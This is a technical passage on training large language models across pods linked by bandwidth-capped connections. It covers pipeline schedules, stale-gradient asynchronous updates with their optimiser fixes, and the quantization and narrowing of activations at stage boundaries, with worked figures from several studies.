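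DualPipe feeds microbatches in from both ends of the pipeline, so each group of chips has to hold two stages, and the pipeline contains two copies of every parameter. The copies' weight gradients have to be combined at every update, which matters much more under a bandwidth cap than on DeepSeek's network. In the four-pod example, the first and fourth pods would both hold the first and last stages, and combining their gradients for 202 billion parameters would send 405 GB in each direction per update, compared with 4.3 GB of activations for 16 microbatches. A developer working under a cap would do better with a zero-bubble schedule.

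The table applies these formulas to the four pods with 16 microbatches and instant transfers.

| Schedule | Idle time per batch | Data across pod boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPipe | 291 ms | One vector per token each way |
| 1F1B | 291 ms | Same |
| Interleaved, two blocks per pod | 146 ms | Double |
| Zero-bubble | 97 ms | Same as 1F1B |
| DualPipe | 65 ms | Same as 1F1B, plus weight gradients |

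### When computation hides a transfer

Transfers do take time, but chips can compute while data is moving. Let x be the time one microbatch's data takes to cross a boundary in one direction. If the software does nothing else during a transfer, each microbatch costs c + x. If it overlaps the two perfectly, each microbatch costs whichever is larger. The computation therefore hides the transfer completely only if

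x ≤ c.

Overlap can at best double the speed, and only when x and c are equal. DeepSeek was close to this case, with a communication-to-computation ratio of about 1:1, and its engineers report that they could hide the transfers fully. They say this will hold for larger models as long as the ratio stays constant.

Overlapping transfers with computation saves little time under a severe bandwidth cap. At 1,000 Mb/s per link, sending the 268 MB for one microbatch takes 2.15 seconds, while the computation takes 0.097 seconds, so even perfect overlap saves only 4% of the total time.

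The schedule also determines how much computation is available to hide each transfer. GPipe sends only activations during the forward phase and only activation gradients during the backward phase, so half of each link's capacity is always unused. It would need 66 Gb/s links to keep up with a 32-millisecond forward pass, and at 22 Gb/s it would run at half speed. Under 1F1B, activations and activation gradients cross at the same time in opposite directions, so 22 Gb/s is enough.

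Even 1F1B needs a change to reach full speed on such links. The first pod needs ten microbatches in flight, but the standard schedule allows only four, which would limit the pipeline to 40% of full speed. To fix this, the first pod starts ten microbatches before it begins alternating between forward and backward passes, and the other pods also start correspondingly more than in the standard schedule.

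### Latency and bandwidth

A slow connection can have high latency, low bandwidth or both. Latency is the fixed delay before data arrives, regardless of its size, and bandwidth is the amount of data that can arrive per second. Schedules can hide latency by keeping many microbatches in transit at once, but each microbatch still needs a share of the bandwidth.

Adding both to the earlier derivation gives an approximate time for a batch, assuming that the pods keep enough microbatches in flight:

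batch time ≈ (M − 1) × max(c, x) + P × c + 2(P − 1)(x + λ).

Here λ is the latency of one crossing. The last two terms are the time one microbatch needs to go through the whole pipeline and back, and the first term is the time the other microbatches take to follow it. With instant transfers, the formula reduces to (M + P − 1) × c.

Latency appears only in the last term, so it delays each batch once. In the four-pod example, a latency of 100 milliseconds adds 0.6 seconds to every batch. At 22 Gb/s, this makes a batch of 16 microbatches 25% slower and a batch of 2,048 microbatches 0.3% slower. Latency also had a small effect in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, who used a batch of about the larger size.

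Low bandwidth affects the first term. When x is larger than c, every additional microbatch adds another x to the batch time. Cutting the same batch into more, smaller microbatches shortens each transfer but doesn't reduce the total transfer time, because the total number of bytes is the same.

### Updating without waiting

In an asynchronous schedule, microbatches from the next batch directly follow those of the current one, so the pipeline never empties and there is no idle time at the start or end of a batch.

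*One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (Zmushko, Petrov et al., 2026) uses DeepSeek's formulas to estimate how much time this saves. For 16 stages and 16 microbatches, it estimates that 1F1B takes 1.94 times as long as a schedule without bubbles, a zero-bubble schedule 1.31 times and DualPipe 1.29 times. With 64 microbatches, the figures are 1.23, 1.08 and 1.07. These estimates assume that computation hides all communication, which a low bandwidth cap prevents.

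Schedules that don't wait for slow transfers produce stale gradients. The pods update their parameters while a microbatch travels to the end of the pipeline and back, so its gradients belong to an older version of the model.

PipeDream, the system that introduced 1F1B in 2019, updates a stage's parameters after every backward pass. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) describes how PipeDream handles these changes with weight stashing. Each stage keeps a copy of the weights it used for a microbatch's forward pass and reuses it for the backward pass. The resulting gradient is correct for the old weights, but the stage applies it to the current ones.

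If each stage updates its weights after every microbatch, stage i of P applies gradients that are P − i updates old. In a 16-stage pipeline, the last stage has no delay, while the first applies gradients that are 15 updates old and has to store 15 old versions of its weights.

Those figures assume fast links. The first stage's staleness equals the number of other microbatches in flight when it starts a new one. At 22 Gb/s the first of the four example pods has ten in flight, so its gradients would be about nine updates old instead of three. None of the experiments below tests delays caused by slow transfers.

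PipeDream-2BW, a later version, makes the delay equal for all stages. Each stage adds up the gradients of a whole batch before it updates, and by then only the previous batch is certain to have come back. According to Zmushko and colleagues, every stage has a staleness of exactly one update as long as a batch contains at least P − 1 microbatches. In the four-pod example with slow links, a batch would need at least nine microbatches, which is still fewer than Meta's 16. Each pod needs only one extra copy of its weights, which at 32 bits per number takes 3.2 GB on each of the example's 80 GB chips.

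### Correcting for unequal delays

AdamW, long the standard optimiser for language models, works badly with PipeDream's delays. Ajanthan and colleagues trained a 134-million-parameter model in eight stages on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 30.6 with GPipe and 99.5 with PipeDream, a loss gap of about 1.2 nats per token.

Their remedy uses momentum, which makes each update continue partly in the direction of the last one. If w is the vector of weights, γ the strength of the momentum and η the learning rate, the update is

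d_t = γ (w_t − w_{t−1})

w_{t+1} = w_t + d_t − η (1 − γ) g,

where g is the delayed gradient. With γ close to 1, the weights move in a nearly constant direction, so it is possible to guess roughly where they will be when the gradient arrives. The method computes g at the weights plus d, which is a step towards that place. In practice, the change amounts to replacing AdamW with an existing optimiser called NAdam and raising its momentum setting to 0.99.

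With this method, the asynchronous model reached a perplexity of 27.7, slightly better than GPipe. A 1-billion-parameter model split into eight stages also beat GPipe. The GPipe runs used AdamW, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the delay. The larger run was also short, since its 50,000 iterations would cover only about 0.4 billion tokens at the smaller model's batch size.

When Ajanthan and colleagues lengthened the pipeline from 4 stages to 24 by adding layers, their asynchronous method's training time grew 2.5-fold, compared with 8.5-fold for GPipe. However, lack of memory had restricted GPipe to four microbatches, which by the formula above leaves 24 stages idle 85% of the time. With 64 microbatches, the figure would be 26%. The asynchronous model compared less well on loss as the number of stages rose. Ajanthan and colleagues call this a slight degradation, but Zmushko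 and colleagues cite the 16-stage result as a loss gap of more than 0.2. That is larger than the 0.12 increase in loss that came from making Fahim and Karim's model too deep and narrow.

Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, studied why staleness does more damage as the number of stages grows. They trained the same 95-million-parameter model several times, dividing it into more stages each time, up to 32. With plain PipeDream, training with 32 stages was up to 5.8 times slower to reach a given loss.

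Jung and colleagues trace the problem to Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. This works well if the directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature line up with individual parameters. If one of these directions instead mixes many parameters, the updates swing back and forth along it, and a gradient that arrives late may push the weights the wrong way. In the convergence bound they prove, the delay is multiplied by the degree of misalignment.

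Basis rotation changes the coordinates in which Adam works. For each weight matrix, the optimiser estimates the main directions of curvature from recent gradients, by default every ten updates. It expresses the gradient in those directions, uses Adam to set the step sizes there, and converts the result back. This happens inside one stage, so it adds no traffic between pods.

The table shows how many times more iterations several optimisers needed with 32 stages than with one.

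| Method | Slowdown at 32 stages |
|---|---|
| PipeDream with lower learning rates for delayed stages | 5.43 |
| Ajanthan and colleagues' method | 4.24 |
| Scion | 2.10 |
| Muon | 1.53 |
| SOAP | 1.34 |
| Basis rotation | 1.27 |

SOAP also rotates the coordinates before it applies Adam, which supports the explanation. Muon does not explicitly rotate them, yet it did far better than the methods based on Adam alone.

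Basis rotation also needed 76.8% fewer iterations than the best earlier asynchronous method at 1 billion parameters, and 81.7% fewer at 3 billion. The 3-billion-parameter result comes from a run that stopped at 82,000 of 250,000 planned iterations. Both figures compare only asynchronous methods, so they do not show an advantage over synchronous training.

The bubble formula allows a rough comparison with synchronous training. With 32 stages and M microbatches per batch, a synchronous 1F1B pipeline takes 1 + 31/M times as long as one without bubbles. This ratio falls to 1.27 at about 115 microbatches. With more microbatches than that, the synchronous pipeline loses less time to bubbles than basis rotation loses to slower learning.

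Large pods reduce the need for very long pipelines. Jung and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B would need 126 stages if each stage were a single 80 GB chip. With 128 chips in each pod, four stages are enough.

### A delay of one update

Zmushko and colleagues chose PipeDream-2BW's uniform delay instead and asked how much damage a single update of staleness does. If g_t is the gradient for batch t and u_t the update that the optimiser computes from it, training follows

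w_{t+1} = w_t − u_{t−1}(g_{t−1}).

They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, using ten optimisers. Each delayed run used the same optimiser and settings as a synchronous run, so the difference between them measures the effect of the delay alone. Repeated runs varied by about 0.001.

For the 360-million-parameter model, the delay raised AdamW's loss by 0.278 but Muon's by only 0.012. Muon, a newer optimiser that several developers of large models have adopted, averages recent gradients for each weight matrix and rescales the result so that the update is about equally large in every direction. The delay raised the loss by 0.010 to 0.030 for six of the other optimisers, and by 0.043 for NAdam, which Ajanthan and colleagues used.

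Momentum had the most consistent effect. Raising it reduced the gap for every optimiser tested, including those without the look-ahead step that Ajanthan and colleagues considered essential. Zmushko and colleagues suggest that an optimiser with high momentum relies more on its accumulated history and less on the latest, outdated gradient, but they acknowledge that they have no complete explanation. AdamW can't simply use the same high setting, because its loss is worse at 0.99 even without a delay.

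Batch size had an even stronger effect. The gap nearly disappeared with small batches and exceeded 0.1 with large ones even for robust optimisers, although batches that large were already a poor choice for synchronous training. This limits the use of asynchrony for making very large batches more efficient, but the limit matters less because those batches already have the smallest bubbles.

Several simple remedies helped little. Starting the run synchronously reduced AdamW's gap to 0.046, but the loss jumped when the run switched to asynchronous training. Ending the run synchronously hardly helped. A correction that estimates how the gradient has changed since it was computed had no visible effect at low strength and hurt at high strength.

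A method called error feedback worked better. When g_{t−1} arrives, the optimiser can compute the update it should have made one step earlier, u_{t−1}. What it actually applied at that step was u_{t−2}. Error feedback makes the ordinary delayed update and also corrects this mistake:

w_{t+1} = w_t − u_{t−1}(g_{t−1}) + [u_{t−2}(g_{t−2}) − u_{t−1}(g_{t−1})]

= w_t − 2u_{t−1}(g_{t−1}) + u_{t−2}(g_{t−2}).

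Muon's gap fell from 0.012 to 0.005, and AdamW's from 0.278 to 0.028. Adan and NAdam became slightly worse. The method stores one more number per parameter, and each pod can apply it to its own layers without sending any data.

In their largest test, Zmushko and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model that has 10 billion parameters and uses about 0.65 billion of them per token. They used Muon and trained on 200 billion tokens, in batches of 4 million.

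| Training | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Synchronous | 1.906 |
| One-update delay | 1.911 |
| One-update delay with error feedback | 1.906 |

On eight standard benchmarks, the model with error feedback scored slightly higher than the synchronous one on two, slightly lower on five, and the same on one. In runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, the gap did not grow as training lengthened from 50 billion to 200 billion tokens. This is good evidence that one update of staleness need not harm quality, at least up to the size of the benchmarked model. Llama 3.1 405B has 40 times as many parameters and uses all of them for every token.

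The uniform delay matters as much as the choice of optimiser. When Zmushko and colleagues ran the original PipeDream schedule on their smallest model, Muon with high momentum and error feedback matched synchronous training at 4 stages but was more than 0.03 worse at 16 stages.

They also tried WPipe, a schedule that delays only the first half of the model, and it did slightly better still with Muon. However, WPipe requires several stages on each GPU. If pods took the place of GPUs, the data would probably have to cross the capped links more than once, as with interleaving.

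### Which tests used slow links

Most of this evidence is about how delay affects learning. Staleness depends on the order of updates, so researchers can reproduce it on a single fast machine.

| Study | Largest model | How the delay arose | Slow links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajanthan and colleagues | 1 billion | Asynchronous pipeline of 8 stages on 8 GPUs | Possibly in one additional test |
| Jung and colleagues | 3 billion, partial run | Asynchronous pipeline, with up to 32 stages sharing at most 8 GPUs in the main tests | None reported |
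| Zmushko and colleagues | 10 billion, mixture of experts | One-update delay | None reported |

In their additional test, Ajanthan and colleagues used SWARM, the software by Ryabinin and colleagues for training over the internet, on 24 workers with one L4 GPU each and three workers per stage. The simple asynchronous version was unstable, while the version with their correction reached a lower loss than synchronous training. They call the setting realistic but do not report link or training speeds, so the test provides little evidence of how the method performs under a bandwidth cap. Zmushko and colleagues calculate the time saved from formulas and do not measure it either.

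### The ceiling that no schedule can lift

Asynchrony removes idle time at the start and end of each batch, but it doesn't reduce the bytes sent per token, so it can't raise the throughput limit set by the link rate. The table shows the four pods' throughput as a share of their full computing speed, calculated with the batch-time formula assuming no latency.

| Rate per link | Synchronous, 16 microbatches | Synchronous, 2,048 microbatches | Asynchronous |
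|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 84% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 22 Gb/s | 64% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 1 Gb/s | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

At 1 Gb/s, asynchrony makes training with small batches about a third faster, because a batch spends much of its time filling and emptying a slow pipeline. The gain is greater in a longer pipeline, reaching almost threefold with 16 pods of 32 chips and 16 microbatches. It disappears with 2,048 microbatches in the four-pod pipeline. In each case the limit is 4.5%, or about 3,800 tokens per second. If an asynchronous run needs more tokens to reach the same loss, the extra training time offsets part of the gain.

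A regulator can therefore calculate a pipeline's maximum speed under a given cap without knowing its schedule, using only the link rate and the number of bytes sent across a boundary per token. A developer can reduce that number of bytes by compressing the activations and their gradients.

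## Sending activations and gradients with fewer bits

Training software normally sends each number in an activation vector as 16 bits. Quantization replaces each number with a shorter code, such as a 4-bit code that represents one of 16 levels. The receiving pod turns the codes back into ordinary numbers before computing with them. Four-bit codes reduce the traffic by a factor of almost four, but the restored numbers differ slightly from the originals.

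### Scale, round, send, restore

Suppose a pod has to send the activations 0.70, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.06 as whole numbers between −7 and 7, which fit into 4 bits.

1. **Scale.** The pod divides the largest absolute value by 7, which gives a scale of 0.10. It then divides every activation by the scale: 7, −3.2, 1.8, 0.6.
2. **Round.** The results become 7, −3, 2 and 1.
3. **Send.** The four codes cross the link together with the scale.
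4. **Restore.** The receiving pod multiplies the codes by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

Each error is at most half the scale, or 0.05. But if the first activation were 14 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 2.0. The other three would round to zero, and the receiving pod would get 14, 0, 0 and 0. Language models produce such outliers, and *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) describes how they can dominate the range of a 4-bit format and destabilise training.

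The usual remedy is to divide each vector into small groups with separate scales, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. The scales also take up bandwidth. A 16-bit scale adds a quarter of a bit per number in a group of 64, and two bits per number in a group of eight.

### Why activation errors do more damage

Data-parallel training tolerates heavy compression of weight gradients, partly because every replica makes its own rounding errors. If the errors of 128 replicas are independent and zero on average, averaging the gradients makes the error about 11 times smaller. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) points out that pipelines lack this protection. Each stage holds different layers, so no other pod has a version of the same activation to average with, and the next stage uses the activation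 with its full compression error.

Rounding that is correct on average can still bias later calculations. Suppose a value of 0.5 rounds to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average is still 0.5, but if the next layer squares it, the average result is 0.5 instead of 0.25. *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2022) shows that the nonlinear steps in a neural network bias the weight gradients in this way. Processing more tokens averages out random errors but does not remove the bias.

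Errors also build up from boundary to boundary. When Wang and colleagues used 2 bits for activations and 4 for their gradients, plain quantization worked fairly well with two stages and poorly with more. *Subspace Networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much an error at one layer can change the weight gradients of the layers below it. This bound grows exponentially with depth if the weight matrices amplify vectors strongly enough. Actual errors can be far smaller than the bound, and a pipeline of four pods compresses its activations at only three boundaries.

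Error feedback, a standard correction for weight gradients, doesn't carry over to activations either. (Zmushko and colleagues' correction for stale gradients has the same name but a different purpose.) The sender stores each rounding error and adds it to the next message, which works for weight gradients because every step produces a new gradient for the same parameters. As *Echo* (2026) explains, an activation crosses the boundary only once, so there is no later message in which to correct it. Rudakov, Beznosikov and colleagues (2024), in *Activations and Gradients Compression for Model-Parallel Training*, tried error feedback at stage boundaries and found no gain in accuracy over plain compression.

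### AQ-SGD: sending only the changes

Wang and colleagues found a way to give activations a history. Their method, AQ-SGD, relies on training that goes through the same examples several times. On the first visit to an example, the sender transmits its activations uncompressed and both sides store them. On later visits, it sends only the quantized change, and both sides update their copies:

m ← m + Q(a − m),

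where a is the new activation, m the stored copy and Q the quantization. If the changes are a tenth as large as the activations, the rounding errors also shrink to about a tenth. The changes become smaller as training settles down, so the errors do too. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, up to a constant factor, under standard assumptions and a limit on the relative rounding error.

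They fine-tuned two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained DeBERTa on two classification tasks and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and research abstracts. Each pipeline had eight machines with one V100 GPU each. With 2 to 4 bits for activations and 4 to 8 for activation gradients, the loss fell almost as fast as with 32-bit communication, while plain quantization ended at a worse loss or diverged.

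On 100 Mb/s links, GPT-2 training processed 3.4 sequences per second with 3-bit activations and 6-bit gradients, compared with 0.5 at 32 bits. With the same compression on 10 Gb/s links, it processed 4.0. Wang and colleagues report that AQ-SGD reached a given loss up to 4.3 times sooner than the 32-bit run. Ordinary training uses 16 bits and would send half as much data as that run, so the gain over it would be smaller.

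These links were also much less restrictive than they would be for a pod of 128 H100s. GPT-2, at about 4,000 tokens per second and 1,600 numbers per vector, needs roughly 105 Mb/s at 16 bits, whereas each link in the running example needs 22 Gb/s.

AQ-SGD compresses nothing on the first pass through the data, so it is poorly suited to pretraining, which usually goes through most of its text only once. Storage is also an obstacle. Wang and colleagues needed about 1 TB for GPT-2, on datasets of at most 7 million tokens. Llama's run covered about 16 trillion tokens, and storing their vectors at 16 bits would take roughly half an exabyte on each side of every boundary. Wang and colleagues successfully trained GPT-2 from random weights, but with 20 passes over the same small datasets. They suggest storing only typical activations and sending the difference from the nearest one, but leave this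 for future work.

### TAH-Quant: limiting the error in a single pass

*TAH-QUANT* (2025) does without stored activations and reduces the rounding error directly, in three ways.

The first is dividing each token's vector into small tiles of 64 numbers, each with its own scale and zero point. The zero point lets the levels cover exactly the range from the tile's smallest value to its largest, wherever that range lies.

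The second is to allocate bits unevenly across tiles. For each tile, the software divides every absolute value by the sum of the tile's absolute values, p_k = |a_k| / Σ|a|, and computes the entropy −Σ p_k log p_k. Entropy is high if the values are similar in size and low if one of them dominates. The 80% of tiles with the highest entropy get 4 bits per number and the rest get 3.

Tiles with a dominant value can manage with 3 bits because of the third step, a Hadamard transform. It replaces the numbers in a tile with sums and differences of all of them, which spreads an outlier across the whole tile. Applied to the earlier group with the outlier, 14, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.06, it gives

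6.96, 7.22, 6.72 and 7.10.

The transformed values span a range of only 0.50, which 4 bits divide into 15 steps of 0.033. After these are rounded and the transform is reversed, the receiver gets 13.99, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.05. Plain rounding had turned the last three numbers into zeros.

The outlier's position affects the range of the sums. In first place, it enters all four sums with a plus sign, and the zero point absorbs their common offset. In any other place, it would enter half of them with a minus sign, and the range would run from about −7 to 7. TAH-Quant therefore swaps the largest value into first place before the transform, but only for tiles where that value is more than twice the second largest. In a 500-step test, this rule gave a loss of 2.55, compared with 2.60 for transforming every tile and 2.63 for transforming none.

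The codes average 3.8 bits per number, and the scales, zero points and records of each tile's bit width add 0.61. The total of 4.41 bits gives a compression ratio of 3.6. The calculations added about 1% to the training time of a four-stage pipeline.

For the speed tests, *TAH-QUANT* used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on eight machines with one RTX 3090 each. The table gives tokens per second, with the bits for activations and activation gradients in brackets.

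| Link | Uncompressed (32/32) | AQ-SGD (4/8) | TAH-Quant (about 4/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 2,600 | 4,749 | 5,650 |
| 500 Mb/s | 2,482 | 4,311 | 5,749 |
| 300 Mb/s | 1,761 | 4,369 | 5,120 |
| 100 Mb/s | 751 | 3,310 | 4,045 |

At 100 Mb/s, TAH-Quant was 5.4 times as fast as 32-bit communication, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 4.3. Part of TAH-Quant's lead over AQ-SGD probably comes from sending gradients with 6 bits instead of 8.

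The pretraining tests measured quality on a single server, without slow links. A Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters, split into four pipeline stages, was trained on 6 billion tokens. Its validation perplexity was nearly identical with TAH-Quant (20.64) and with 16-bit communication (20.67). In a run with 8 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens, the two perplexities stayed within 0.013 of each other. Both runs were short for their model sizes, with about 5 and 0.3 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in compute-optimal training.

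Fewer bits worked less well. In another test, the loss after 600 steps was 2.49 with 4 bits for every tile and 2.58 with 3 bits. With 2 bits for most tiles, the loss fell only from 3.31 to 3.15 in 600 steps.

### Activation gradients need more care

The results above mostly use more bits for activation gradients than for activations. Rudakov and colleagues tested the two separately on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, divided into four stages:

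| Activations | Activation gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | Uncompressed | 93.0% |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 93.0% |
| 4 bits | 6 bits | 91.8% |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 82.7% |
| 2 bits | 8 bits | 92.1% |
| 2 bits | 4 bits | 83.9% |

Reducing the gradients from 8 bits to 4 did far more harm than reducing the activations from 4 bits to 2. Rudakov and colleagues suggest that a model can adapt to compressed activations, but that errors in the gradients disrupt the optimisation.

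The same problem occurs in language models. With plain 4-bit gradients, the loss in one of the *TAH-QUANT* tests rose from 2.87 to 6.04 within 600 steps. In a longer pretraining run, the loss became undefined after 1.9 billion tokens even with 8-bit gradients, and the run recovered only when it resumed from a checkpoint and used 10-bit gradients. Gradients are often tiny, around 0.00001 in these tests, so coarse rounding easily turns them into zeros.

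Under a link cap, the direction that uses more bits per value limits throughput. With 4-bit activations and 8-bit gradients, the link can carry at most twice as many tokens as at 16 bits. With 10-bit gradients, the gain is only 1.6-fold, however few bits the activations use. The saving is somewhat larger under an uplink cap. With the same 4-bit activations and 8-bit gradients, a middle pod sends 12 bits for each activation and its gradient instead of 32, a 2.7-fold reduction.

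Better quantization may make 4-bit gradients usable. With TAH-Quant's full procedure applied to 4-bit gradients, the loss fell from 2.87 to 2.52 over the same 600 steps in which training with plain rounding diverged.

Error feedback is also more promising in this direction. *Optimus-CC* (2023) saves the compression error from one microbatch's gradients and adds it to the next microbatch's. The pods sum the weight gradients of all microbatches before they update, so much of the error cancels within the batch. Compressing the same gradients without this correction caused a severe drop in quality, and the correction almost eliminated that drop. Rudakov and colleagues saw no benefit from error feedback, but they also compressed activations and carried errors from one batch to the next.

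*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines training each stage on its own prediction objective, so that stages send no activation gradients back. This halves the traffic, but its effect on quality matters more because it changes the training method.

### Four-bit traffic in 2026

In *FP4Quant*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of 4-bit communication at a larger scale. Their method also combines small groups with a Hadamard transform, but uses a 4-bit floating-point format, whose levels lie closer together near zero. They trained Qwen-7B for 10,000 iterations on web pages about mathematics.

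| Communication between stages | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.1505 |
| FP4Quant, groups of 64 | 2.1525 |
| FP4Quant, groups of 128 | 2.1552 |
| FP4Quant, groups of 256 | 2.1626 |
| FP4Quant, groups of 512 | 3.4270 |
| TAH-Quant | 2.1653 |

The loss gap is only 0.002 with the smallest groups. TAH-Quant's gap of 0.015 is larger than in its own paper but still small. The failure with groups of 512 shows that there is little room to save bits on scales by using larger groups. FP4Quant needs two scales per group, which at 16 bits each would add half a bit per number in groups of 64.

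The run most likely started from Qwen's published weights rather than from scratch. The uncompressed model answered 54% of the questions correctly on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, which it could hardly have learned to do from 10,000 iterations on mathematical web pages. A trained model may react differently to rounding than a new one.

Liu and colleagues also compressed the exchanges of tensor parallelism, which occur in every layer. With groups of 64, the gap there was 0.080, forty times the gap at stage boundaries. This fits the explanation that errors accumulate with each compression, and it is another reason to keep tensor parallelism inside the pod.

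Sending eight bits per value is safer than sending fewer. *TACO* (2026) sends tensor-parallel traffic in an 8-bit floating-point format, which Liu and colleagues describe as nearly lossless. A pipeline compresses its data far less often than tensor parallelism does, so the same format should work at a few stage boundaries. It may also suit activation gradients better than the 8-bit integers that failed in the TAH-Quant run, because it can represent very small values.

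### When compression takes longer than it saves

Quantization takes time on both sides of a link, and on a fast link this can exceed the time saved by the shorter transfer. In *Does compressing activations help model parallel training?*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this tradeoff in more than 160 settings with BERT-Large, a 345-million-parameter language model.

The pretraining runs used four machines with four V100s each, connected at 10 Gb/s. An iteration took 1,422 milliseconds without compression, 2,435 with 2-bit activations and 2,595 with 4-bit activations. In the 4-bit run, encoding and decoding for tensor parallelism took 356 milliseconds, and waiting and transfers between stages took 836 milliseconds longer than without compression. The software also compressed tensor-parallel traffic, and it could not quantize the activation gradients. The 4-bit run did not reduce quality,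 as its model scored 83.1 on a set of language tasks, compared with 82.9 for the uncompressed one. Only a small learned network that narrows the activations saved much time without harming quality.

The result says little about tightly capped links. If transfers and computation do not overlap, compression pays off when

x (1 − 1/r) > e,

where x is the time for an uncompressed transfer, r the compression ratio and e the time for encoding and decoding. In the running example, a microbatch takes 2.15 seconds to cross a 1 Gb/s link, so a ratio of 4 saves 1.6 seconds. Even if encoding and decoding took as long as all of a pod's computation on the microbatch, 0.097 seconds, the pod would still come out far ahead. On fast links there is little to gain: Liu and colleagues connected all their GPUs through Nvidia's NVLink, and 4-bit pipeline traffic made training only 1% faster.

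### Sending only the largest values

Top-k sparsification keeps the largest values in a vector and replaces the rest with zeros. The sender must also send the positions of the values it keeps, which reduces the saving. The simplest way is to add one bit per number to mark whether it was kept. Keeping 20% of 16-bit values then takes 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.2 bits per number.

Rudakov and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model with top-k compression at three stage boundaries. The ratios below apply this formula to the activations.

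| Values kept | Compression ratio | Loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 3.05 | n/a |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.11 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.27 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 3.51 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 4.31 | 1.26 |

At a compression ratio of about 4, top-k did far more damage than 4-bit quantization in the other studies. In these runs, the activation gradients used the same positions as the activations, so the sender did not have to transmit the positions again. When Rudakov and colleagues chose the positions separately at 10%, the loss rose to 8.0. Bian and colleagues got similarly poor results when they pretrained BERT using top-k, with a score of 51.6 instead of 82.9.

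The accuracy of a model trained with strong compression can also depend on keeping that compression at inference. ResNet-18 trained with only the top 10% of values kept reached 91.9% accuracy with compression on at inference and 75.9% with it off. With 4-bit activations and 8-bit gradients, switching the compression off made no difference.

### How far fewer bits can go

Going from 16 bits to 4 gives a compression ratio of at most 4, and going to 2 bits at most 8. Sending the quantization scales along with the values lowers both ratios. The table shows the link rate that the four example pods would need to run at full speed if activations and activation gradients both used the given number of bits.

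| Bits per number | Compression ratio | Rate per link |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 22 Gb/s |
| 8 | 2 | 11 Gb/s |
| 4.41 (TAH-Quant with its scales) | 3.6 | 6.1 Gb/s |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 Gb/s |
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 Gb/s |
| 1 | 16 | 1.4 Gb/s |

The evidence for pretraining supports about 4 bits per number for activations and, so far, 8 to 10 for activation gradients. Even with 1 bit per number and no scales, a pipeline running at full speed would need more than the 1,000 Mb/s that Lucid Computing proposes, which is the highest of the three caps. A pipeline would have to send fewer numbers per token to run at full speed under any of them.

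## Narrowing the activations themselves at stage boundaries

A pod can also reduce its traffic by sending a shorter vector. If it turns Llama's 16,384 activations per token into 164 numbers, traffic falls about a hundredfold, even at 16 bits per number. The four example pods would then need about 220 Mb/s per link instead of 22 Gb/s. The activation gradients shrink by the same factor, so a middle pod's uplink would carry 440 Mb/s, less than half of Lucid Computing's cap.

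Two companies that train models over the internet, Pluralis and Macrocosmos, have reported compression of about a hundredfold with almost no loss of quality. Tests published in 2026, including some by Macrocosmos, showed a larger loss.

### Why a shorter vector might be enough

The layers of a language model have residual connections, so each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. The vector at a stage boundary is therefore the sum of the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token at the start, and everything the layers have added since.

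The embedding does not need to cross the link. The sending pod can subtract it, and the receiving pod can add it back from its own copy of the embedding table. To do this, the receiver needs only the token's ID, which takes 17 bits for Llama.

Janson and colleagues examined what remains after this subtraction in a model with 150 million parameters and vectors of 1,024 numbers, which they had trained for 3,000 steps. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors extends furthest and gives each direction a singular value σ. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the vectors, called their energy. The top k of d directions hold this share of it:

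share = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²).

At each of the seven stage boundaries, about 250 directions held 99% of the activations' energy. Sending only the coordinates along those directions would compress the activations fourfold. Hundredfold compression would leave about ten directions, so the model would have to learn to fit the information later layers use into far fewer directions than it normally does.

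*Subspace Networks*, a paper by Pluralis researchers, presents evidence that trained models already come close to this. It tracks the "stable rank" of the matrices that write each layer's results, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank fell sharply during the training of a 2-billion-parameter model, and it is also very low in published Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi models.

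A low stable rank is limited evidence that a few directions hold most of a matrix's energy. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 1 has a stable rank of 1,100 / 100 = 11, but its top 11 directions hold only 10% of the energy.

### Bottleneck layers

The simplest way to narrow a vector is to add a learned layer on each side of the link. The sending pod multiplies its whole output x by a d × k matrix E and sends the k results. The receiving pod multiplies them by a k × d matrix D to restore the full width:

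b = xE

x̂ = bD.

Both matrices train along with the rest of the model. In tests by Bian and colleagues, a small learned network of this general type worked well for BERT.

Stronger compression at many boundaries works much worse. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) tested bottleneck layers modelled on those in SWARM. Training became markedly worse as they increased the number of pipeline stages from two to eight.

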